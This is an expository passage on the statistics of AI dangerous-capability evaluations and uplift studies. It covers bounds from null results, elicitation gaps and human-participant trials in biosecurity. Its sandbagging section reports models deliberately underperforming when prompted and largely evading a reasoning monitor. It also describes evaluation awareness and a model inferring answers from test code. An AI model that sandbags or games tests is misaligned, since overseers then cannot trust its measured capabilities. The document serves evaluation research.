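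Evaluators can use fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive. In a sequential test, they update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop when it reaches a limit set in advance. Suppose they want to distinguish a 5 percent success rate from 1 percent, with about a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.96 and each success by 5. They can declare the rate low when the ratio falls to about 0.05, which takes 72 attempts if all of them fail. If the true rate is 1 percent, the test takes about 110 attempts on average, compared with 181 for the fixed design. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is truly absent.

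Evaluators have to set the limits in advance. If they rerun an ordinary statistical test after every attempt and stop at the first favourable result, they get many chances to be wrong, so the real error rate is higher than 5 percent.

The same problem arises when developers test many capabilities at once. If a model is just at the danger threshold for ten capabilities, and each test independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing it, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one test will. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each test then has to meet the 0.5 percent level, which takes 104 clean attempts instead of 59. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version based on the Simes correction, which applies that strict standard to the strongest result and progressively looser ones to the rest.

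### When attempts are not independent

The calculations so far treat every attempt as independent evidence. But the 20 attempts in the invented test might have been five tries at each of four tasks. If the model lacks a skill that one task requires, it will probably fail all five tries at that task, so the last four add little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 when results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 when they are always the same. For groups of m attempts, the effective sample size is

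n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. In one of Kaur's examples, a benchmark with 25 variants of each prompt and a correlation of 0.1 provides only as much information as 29 percent of its prompts would if they were independent.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the correlation on two real benchmarks. It was 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school mathematics problem, and about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. For four tasks with five tries each, a correlation of 0.04 raises the upper bound from 14 to 16 percent, while 0.74 reduces the effective sample size to five attempts and raises the bound to about 45 percent. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula is only an approximation, and a fuller model of clustered data gives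 a bound nearer 40 percent.

Qiu's experiment also shows that the ordinary calculation can understate uncertainty when problems share templates. When 100 mathematics problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one selection of problems to the next. When they came from 10 templates, with 10 variants of each, it varied by 9.2 points. The usual 95 percent intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

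After a null result, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from the test itself, because every attempt had the same outcome, so the estimate has to come from elsewhere. Qiu took it from earlier data. On SWE-bench, the public results of ten other systems were usually enough to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary. But those systems solved between 10 and 90 percent of the tasks, and the correlation may be different where nearly every attempt fails.

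An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from 20 different tasks than from 20 tries at one task. Evaluators should also state what they counted. Kaur points to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell how often an individual response was harmful.

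### From thousands of trials to billions

People may use a released model billions of times, far more than anyone can test it. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes the model comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion uses would include about a hundred (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*).

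A clean test is more informative if the evaluator also records how close each prompt came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to forecast what will happen at a larger scale. For each prompt, it estimates the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or, with less compute, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

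They then look at how the risk of the riskiest prompts grows with the size of the test. The riskiest of 1,000 prompts is usually more dangerous than the riskiest of 100. If they convert each prompt's risk, a probability p, to the score −log(−log p), the highest scores tend to rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect this pattern. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

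They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. They extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand and drew the test and "deployment" prompts from the same source.

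The forecasts become unreliable when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A better forecasting formula won't solve the problem if a model's responses to common prompts are a poor guide to its responses to rare ones. The researchers instead trained models to make their worst behaviour easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. Developers can do this, but outside evaluators have to test the model they are given.

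Angell and colleagues try to observe rare outputs directly without sampling millions of answers. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for how much more likely it was than the original to give each answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

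In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and repeatedly shift sampling effort toward partly written answers that look more likely to end in harm.

These methods are useful for estimating how often safeguards or refusal training will fail. Using them for a capability evaluation would require a similar measure of near misses, such as how many steps of a long hacking task the model completed. The methods can't extrapolate if the model makes no progress on any task.

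### The experience with aircraft software

Software engineers ran into the limits of testing decades ago. A common requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

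Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. An engineer testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

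Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because frequent faults show up first and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a military-style command and control system. After 6,380 units of running time, the system's estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. Raising that average to 1,054 units, less than a fourfold increase, took almost twelve times as much testing. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

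Any repair can introduce a new fault, so a long clean record from before the repair no longer fully applies. AI developers face a similar problem when they retrain a model after testing it.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining testing with other evidence, such as good design practice and an analysis of the system's structure. They also concluded that this combination still can't show that complex software meets the most demanding reliability requirements.

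The comparison with AI holds only for very low rates. Ordinary testing can check a threshold of 5 percent, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that people use rarely but engineers can test quickly. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, their estimate falls from a million years to 16 days. Short questions with automatic grading may come close to that speed. But the protein-design experiment that Anthropic used to compare Opus 5 with Mythos 5 took up to 24 hours per run, so even 59 clean trials would be a large project.

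### Test tasks and real tasks

Every bound in this section assumes that the test tasks are a good substitute for real ones, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that real tasks don't come from a standard test set. Kaur shows that if harm occurs only on a type of prompt that is very rare in the test but common in real use, a model can pass a test of any practical size and still cause harm almost every time people use it.

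Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

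An upper bound measured with one wording of a request may not hold for a slightly different wording. When Angell and colleagues asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. They then had another model reword the request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimate for one rewording, "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", was 19 percent. An evaluator could have tried the original wording thousands of times without seeing a harmful answer, and the resulting upper bound would have been correct only for that wording.

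## How far can a test understate what a model can do, now or later?

A capability score is mainly a lower bound on what a model can do. Any upper bound holds only for the conditions of the test, because someone with better prompts, better tools or more time may get more out of the same model. A model that fails a task may therefore still be able to do it under better conditions. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

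Even a modest gap in elicitation can remove most of the invented test's value. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in 5 percent of attempts with good elicitation, but in only 1 percent under the test's conditions. It would fail all 20 attempts 82 percent of the time instead of 36 percent, and the null result would lower the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to only 17 percent.

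Successes can also mislead, because a score is a lower bound only on the ability they demonstrate, which may not be the ability the test was meant to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking benchmark in which the model had to build an attack from a known software flaw. It failed, but then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in.

### Prompts and tools

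Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In the first published results on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. With that scaffold, the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

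GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the first test gave it little help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a gain over a stronger baseline. Staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, including its instructions, its command-line tool and how it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points over their previous best scaffold. The improved scaffold reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that an unoptimised one needed.

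Scaffolds by outside developers have made a larger difference on SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks. In late 2024, the best of them raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over the best model with basic tools, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Historically, a new model with basic tools did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so an evaluator who tests a new model with only basic tools may report less ability than people already get from its predecessor. The difference has narrowed in more recent tests, but perhaps only because the benchmark has become too easy.

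Small details of a test can also lower a model's score. Anthropic gave its models crashes from the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the company removed the two most exploitable bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had correctly picked those bugs as the best candidates but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. On another hacking benchmark, Anthropic found that the grader had marked some successful solutions as wrong.

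A score of zero may also understate what a model can do. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra was given five candidate proteins and had to find those that bind a target. Exactly one did, but the model was not told this. It scored 0.0 percent, and its predecessor scored 7.6 percent. Picking one protein at random would give the right answer 20 percent of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model interpreted the question more than its knowledge of biochemistry. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some versions of the model inferred the number of binders from the name of a variable in the test software.

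### Time and computation

Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depends on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. Anthropic attributes the failure to find the fifth partly to the model's weaknesses, such as overconfident conclusions and too little testing of its hypotheses, and partly to a time limit. The model was "severely time constrained" and could run only a limited number of experiments, so Anthropic presents the results as a lower bound.

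Anthropic applies the same label to outside tests of the model's hacking skills. Mythos Preview failed to break through a practice network that simulated industrial equipment, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). But its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so it might or might not have succeeded with a higher one. The two failures would be stronger evidence that the model lacked the skill if its score had levelled off well before the limit.

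A one-day test would also have found no working attack by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI asked the model to attack a widely used browser without expert guidance, with up to 64 copies of it running as assistants. It produced its first working attack after 29 hours, against a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

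Irregular, a security lab that also tested Astra before release, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, but none of the seven hardest. The two sets of targets differed, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, but someone who had read only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

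### Refusals mistaken for inability

Refusals are the easiest cause to correct for, because testers can usually see them. OpenAI reports four tests of laboratory skills in two ways, with refusals counted as failures and with refusals counted as correct answers. It compares each score with a warning level based on how human experts performed:

| Test | Warning level | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as correct |
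|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the know-how test, the result depends on how refusals are scored. The plain score is 17 points below the warning level and would be taken as a null result. The adjusted score, which is deliberately generous and counts every refusal as correct, is 10 points above it. Leaving refusals out, as SecureBio does, would give about 86 percent, which is still above the warning level.

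Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. OpenAI found that such a version did about as well as the ordinary one on three harder biology tests, so refusals probably did not lower the ordinary version's scores much on those tests.

### Sandbagging

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, is harder to catch than one that refuses, because its failures look like ordinary mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found none in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it meant to underperform. By the rule of three, this would put the rate of such cases below about 0.1 percent if the transcripts were independent and the monitor missed nothing.

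Monitors miss some sandbagging, and they miss more with newer models. OpenAI told two models to sandbag on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. The accuracy of both fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all the sandbagged answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11 percent of those from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that if Astra sandbagged covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

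This experiment shows that a model can hide underperformance when told to, not that any model does so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute knew of no unprompted case when it published its findings. But its search covered older models. The same search of newer models would be weaker evidence if their reasoning reveals less about deliberate underperformance.

Sandbagging can make every test miss a dangerous capability, because a dangerous model that deliberately underperforms fails just as a harmless one does. Kaur adds that if a model follows the same strategy whenever it recognises a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

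### Evaluation awareness

Models often recognise that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, had three days to look for deception and sabotage in a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. At a high reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6 percent. OpenAI reports that, because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

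More realistic tests may reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of them. That is still far more than the 0.76 percent in the original records, although those came from a mix of models.

The same data provide limited evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour. Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously harmful or unauthorised actions than its predecessor in the replayed tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being in a test, the reduction was about 57 percent. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but this check can't detect awareness that the models left unstated.

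These measurements come from tests of how a model tends to behave, which awareness of being tested threatens more directly than it threatens capability tests. In a capability test, the danger is that a model that knows it is being tested can sandbag. The knowledge doesn't reduce its ability, and may even make it try harder. The UK AI Security Institute found a few transcripts in which models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. None of these results shows how much awareness alone lowers a capability score.

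### Testing the test

An evaluator can estimate how often a procedure misses a capability by running it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. If the procedure detects the capability in nine runs out of ten, the evaluator can expect a null result for a dangerous model roughly one time in ten.

A detection rate alone is not enough, because a procedure may also raise the alarm about harmless models. Kaur calls the rate at which a procedure succeeds against dangerous models q₁ and the rate for acceptable ones q₀. The discrimination of the procedure, the evidence that one null result provides, is then

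κ = | log₂ [ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ] |

The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur's red-teaming campaign with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 3.17 bits each time it fails. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.85, even five failed campaigns give only 2.92 bits. The procedure finds something almost every time, whatever the model, so the rare occasion when it finds nothing is nearly as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. The last two columns apply these rates to the evaluator in the invented test, who starts at 20 percent:

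| q₁ | q₀ | Bits per failed campaign | Credence after one | Credence after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 2.7% | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 14% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the campaigns are independent, with different operators who share nothing they learn.

According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none publish the detection rate. Even if a procedure finds the capability in 9 out of 10 campaigns against the control, the true detection rate could be as low as 61 percent at 95 percent confidence. With that rate and a false-alarm rate (q₀) of 0.1, one failed campaign would lower the credence to 10 percent instead of 2.7 percent. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure than the detection rate because the evaluator needs a model that is known to be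 acceptable. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, which may understate the strength of the null result.

For the highest thresholds, there may be no suitable control, meaning a model known to have the ability being tested. If no existing model can stand in for a world-leading biologist, evaluators can instead ask human experts to attempt the same task with the same tools and time limit. If the experts also fail, the model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks expert-level ability. If they succeed, the task is possible, but evaluators still don't know whether the prompts and scaffold would bring out the ability in a model that had it.

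A control model may also perform at full ability while the newer model under test recognises the test and holds back. The detection rate measured on the control is then too high for the newer model. In the invented example, if there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous model would hold back in every campaign, no number of failed campaigns could bring the credence that the model is dangerous below 11 percent.

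### Can a test set an upper limit on capability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance, and another scaffold, more training or a new way of interacting with the model might reveal capabilities they missed. Testing the separate skills behind a dangerous task doesn't solve this, because a model that is partly competent at each skill, or narrowly fails at all of them, might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

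A failed test can't prove a capability absent, but the claim that it does not, on its own, provide strong evidence of absence goes too far as a general rule. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5 to 71 percent shows that a poorly elicited score is a bad guide to what a model can do, but not that a score remains a bad guide after evaluators have measured what their procedure detects and spent weeks trying to improve it.

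Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse by people. Evaluators then need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. They can have advantages over attackers, such as access to helpful-only versions and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). But these advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. Evaluators are also more likely to outperform amateurs than to outperform a state with specialists and a large budget. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations don't meet the conditions for this exception.

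Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts do not, and can make a model that was holding back show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it might work where people can supply training examples, as with known software flaws. It can't work for abilities beyond what people can do, because nobody can write the examples.

Another reply is to use a test that is much easier than the real task. OpenAI gives its models laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and asks them to predict the rest. Designing something new would be harder, so the company reasons that a low score may indicate limited ability to help with novel weapons. This reasoning assumes that anyone capable of the real task could also do the easier one. It fails if there is another route to the harm, for example if the model is poor at predicting the measurements itself but good at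 running specialised software that predicts them.

Evaluators can also leave a safety margin, by acting on a score well below the one they believe would be dangerous. OpenAI's four current biology tests for its Critical threshold show how much distance was left in September 2026:

| What the model predicts | Warning level | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | not given |
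| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The first result is close to its warning level. The second is further away, but the previous model scored 0.30, so two more increases of the same size would reach the warning level. OpenAI calls all four levels preliminary. For the three newest tests, it based the levels on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Because the levels are guesses, even a wide margin below one may be smaller than it looks.

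A margin should be larger than the improvement that someone could add before the next test. For hacking, the nearly 10 points that the UK AI Security Institute gained in two weeks is a reasonable minimum, since a determined attacker could spend longer. The less precisely evaluators can measure risk, the wider the margin has to be. This is one reason why the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, calls for better methods of quantitative risk assessment.

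Some developers rely on a related idea, the safety buffer. They test for a weaker skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and treat its absence as a sign that it is safe to continue. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be too short for the next scheduled test to catch, or may not exist. If both skills depend on some third ability, they could appear together, and a better elicitation method could improve both at once.

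The margin below a danger threshold also shrinks as models improve. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its CB-2 threshold for help with new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It had already concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research to the degree described in Anthropic's policy, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

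Together, these methods can support a limited claim, such as that people with stated skills and resources are unlikely to get a certain kind of help from this model before a stated date. This is much weaker than an upper bound on capability, but it is often what a release decision requires. It does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might use abilities that evaluators failed to bring out, even if the evaluators were better at bringing out abilities than human attackers are.

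### How a null result ages

People can keep finding better ways to use a model for years after its weights are fixed. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 to 71 percent, a factor of about 14, without changing the model. About 300 attempts without a success put an upper bound of 1 percent on a model's success rate, but a 14-fold improvement could raise that bound to 14 percent, far above the danger level in the invented test.

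Most gains will be smaller than that, and they may be shrinking. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, with considerable uncertainty, that future models will depend less on scaffolds because developers will train them to work as agents from the start. The narrowing difference on SWE-bench would fit this.

Attempts also become cheaper. The improved scaffold at the UK AI Security Institute reached the same performance with 13 percent of the tokens. If that saving held for a dangerous task, a budget that once covered 50 attempts would cover about 385. With a success rate of 1 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success would rise from 39 to 98 percent, even though the model was no better at the task.

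New information can also make a result out of date. If a model failed because it lacked one piece of knowledge, and someone later publishes it, a user can put it in the prompt. A report of a null result should therefore give the date of the test and describe the tools the testers used, and the developer needs a plan for repeating the test. A comparison between models can hide the age of the evidence. If better tools have made the result for Mythos 5.1 obsolete, the finding for Claude Opus 5.5 that rests on it is obsolete too.

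How serious it is to understate a model's abilities depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it with new tools, restrict further training and strengthen its safeguards. If the company has published the weights, it can still retest the model, but, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, it can't patch the copies that other people already have. A null result for such a model has to remain true under every improvement that anyone makes later.

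## What does a study with human participants show when it finds no significant effect?

Most of the tests described so far grade what a model produces on its own. An uplift study directly measures how much more people can do with the model's help than without it, which also matters when the danger is misuse. Researchers randomly split participants into a group with access to the model and a group with only ordinary resources such as internet search, then give both groups the same task and compare the results.

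A null result in an uplift study usually means that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Readers often take this to mean that there was no difference, but the groups may still have differed, and some participants may have succeeded at the task.

### Significance and equivalence

To test for significance, researchers assume that the model makes no difference and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. This probability is the P value, and by convention a difference is significant if P is below 5 percent. A higher P value means that chance could easily explain the gap, but a real effect might explain it too, especially in a small study, where differences between participants can hide even a large effect.

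*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) objects to calling medical trials "negative" when they find no significant difference between treatments. It cites a review of 71 such trials, of which only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference. Another trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, but they still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

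The trial's confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points, which should have been a warning. A confidence interval is the range of effects that the data do not rule out at a stated level of confidence. The upper bound on a model's success rate after a clean run is one end of such an interval.

Small studies can also miss an effect repeatedly. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent.

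Evaluators have to decide how much help would matter before they can conclude that a model gives less than that. They can then use an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the effect is at least that large until the data make this implausible. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do this for success rates.

Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains the method with invented heart rates for red deer. Suppose a difference of less than 10 beats per minute between walking and rutting is too small to matter. An ordinary test gives a P value of 0.245, which doesn't establish whether the heart rates differ. The researcher then tests whether the difference could be 10 beats or more in either direction. If the data make both possibilities implausible, any real difference is too small to matter. If they exclude only one, the study is inconclusive. The researcher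 can get the same answer by checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −10 and 10.

For misuse, evaluators are concerned only with whether a model makes attackers more competent, so they need to show only that the upper end of the interval lies below the smallest increase that would worry them. The medical statistician Rafael Perera notes that ruling out a smaller increase requires more evidence. Ruling out an increase half as large generally requires about four times as many participants.

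### Two studies from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early uplift study by RAND, an American research institute. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

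Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written with the internet alone, with a P value of 0.64. The scores RAND published for the 12 teams imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the true effect was at least about 1.4 points. The data do count against a very large average effect, such as one that would raise the internet-only teams' average of 3.5 to the 7 needed for a "satisfactory" plan. The evidence is weaker for either model alone, and the interval for the better-scoring one runs from about 1.6 points worse to 1.8 points better.

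One model refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet, so the result partly reflects the model's safeguards. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than access to a model. RAND added a team with much experience with language models, and that team's plan scored 5.24, the highest score. However, fewer experts scored that plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributes the score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model.

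RAND concluded that planning such attacks currently lies beyond the models' "capability frontier". It acknowledged that it had not measured how far beyond, and that unsuitable participants or an unrealistic design could have produced a null result regardless of what the models could do. Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had tested only whether they improve plans.

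The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the answers on a 10-point scale without knowing who had used the model.

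With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. The students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift". The true effect could be larger than 0.88 points, because that figure is an estimate rather than the upper bound that "at most" suggests.

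### Did a correction hide an effect?

OpenAI had applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. It compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it corrected for all 50 combinations, each difference needed a P value below 0.1 percent, instead of 5 percent, to count as significant. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

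Critics objected that the correction was inappropriate, a dispute that Walsh also describes. They argued that the study had one obvious main question, whether access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction. This is a good objection, but it would be decisive only if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure in advance, because researchers who choose one of several measures afterwards can find significance by chance.

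OpenAI was looking for evidence of danger, so correcting for multiple tests made danger harder to find. With 25 people in each group, an uncorrected test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary). After correcting for 50 tests, the effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If evaluators were instead trying to show that a capability is absent, the correction would make it harder to clear a dangerous model.

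OpenAI raised much of this problem itself. It wrote that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be much worse. It also said that the study could detect only very large effects, and it interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. It did not know how large an increase would be dangerous, so it had no agreed limit for an equivalence test.

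### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum funded part of it.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and gave the other 77 access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they could try each task as often as they liked.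 They received safety training but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

Three core tasks represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three. Staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

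| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

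Only four people with access to models and five without completed the core tasks, and the P value was 0.759. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The interval is much less reassuring, because it ranges from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for higher success rates, of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

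The actual counts are better evidence than the verdict "not significant". Given nine successes in total, the chance that exactly four are in the group with models is about 25 percent if the models make no difference and 11 percent if they double the odds of success. The likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no effect is therefore about 0.42. Someone who initially gave a doubling a 20 percent chance and no effect an 80 percent chance should now give a doubling about 9.5 percent. If they knew only that the result was not significant, they should give it about 14 percent.

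### The headline and the interval

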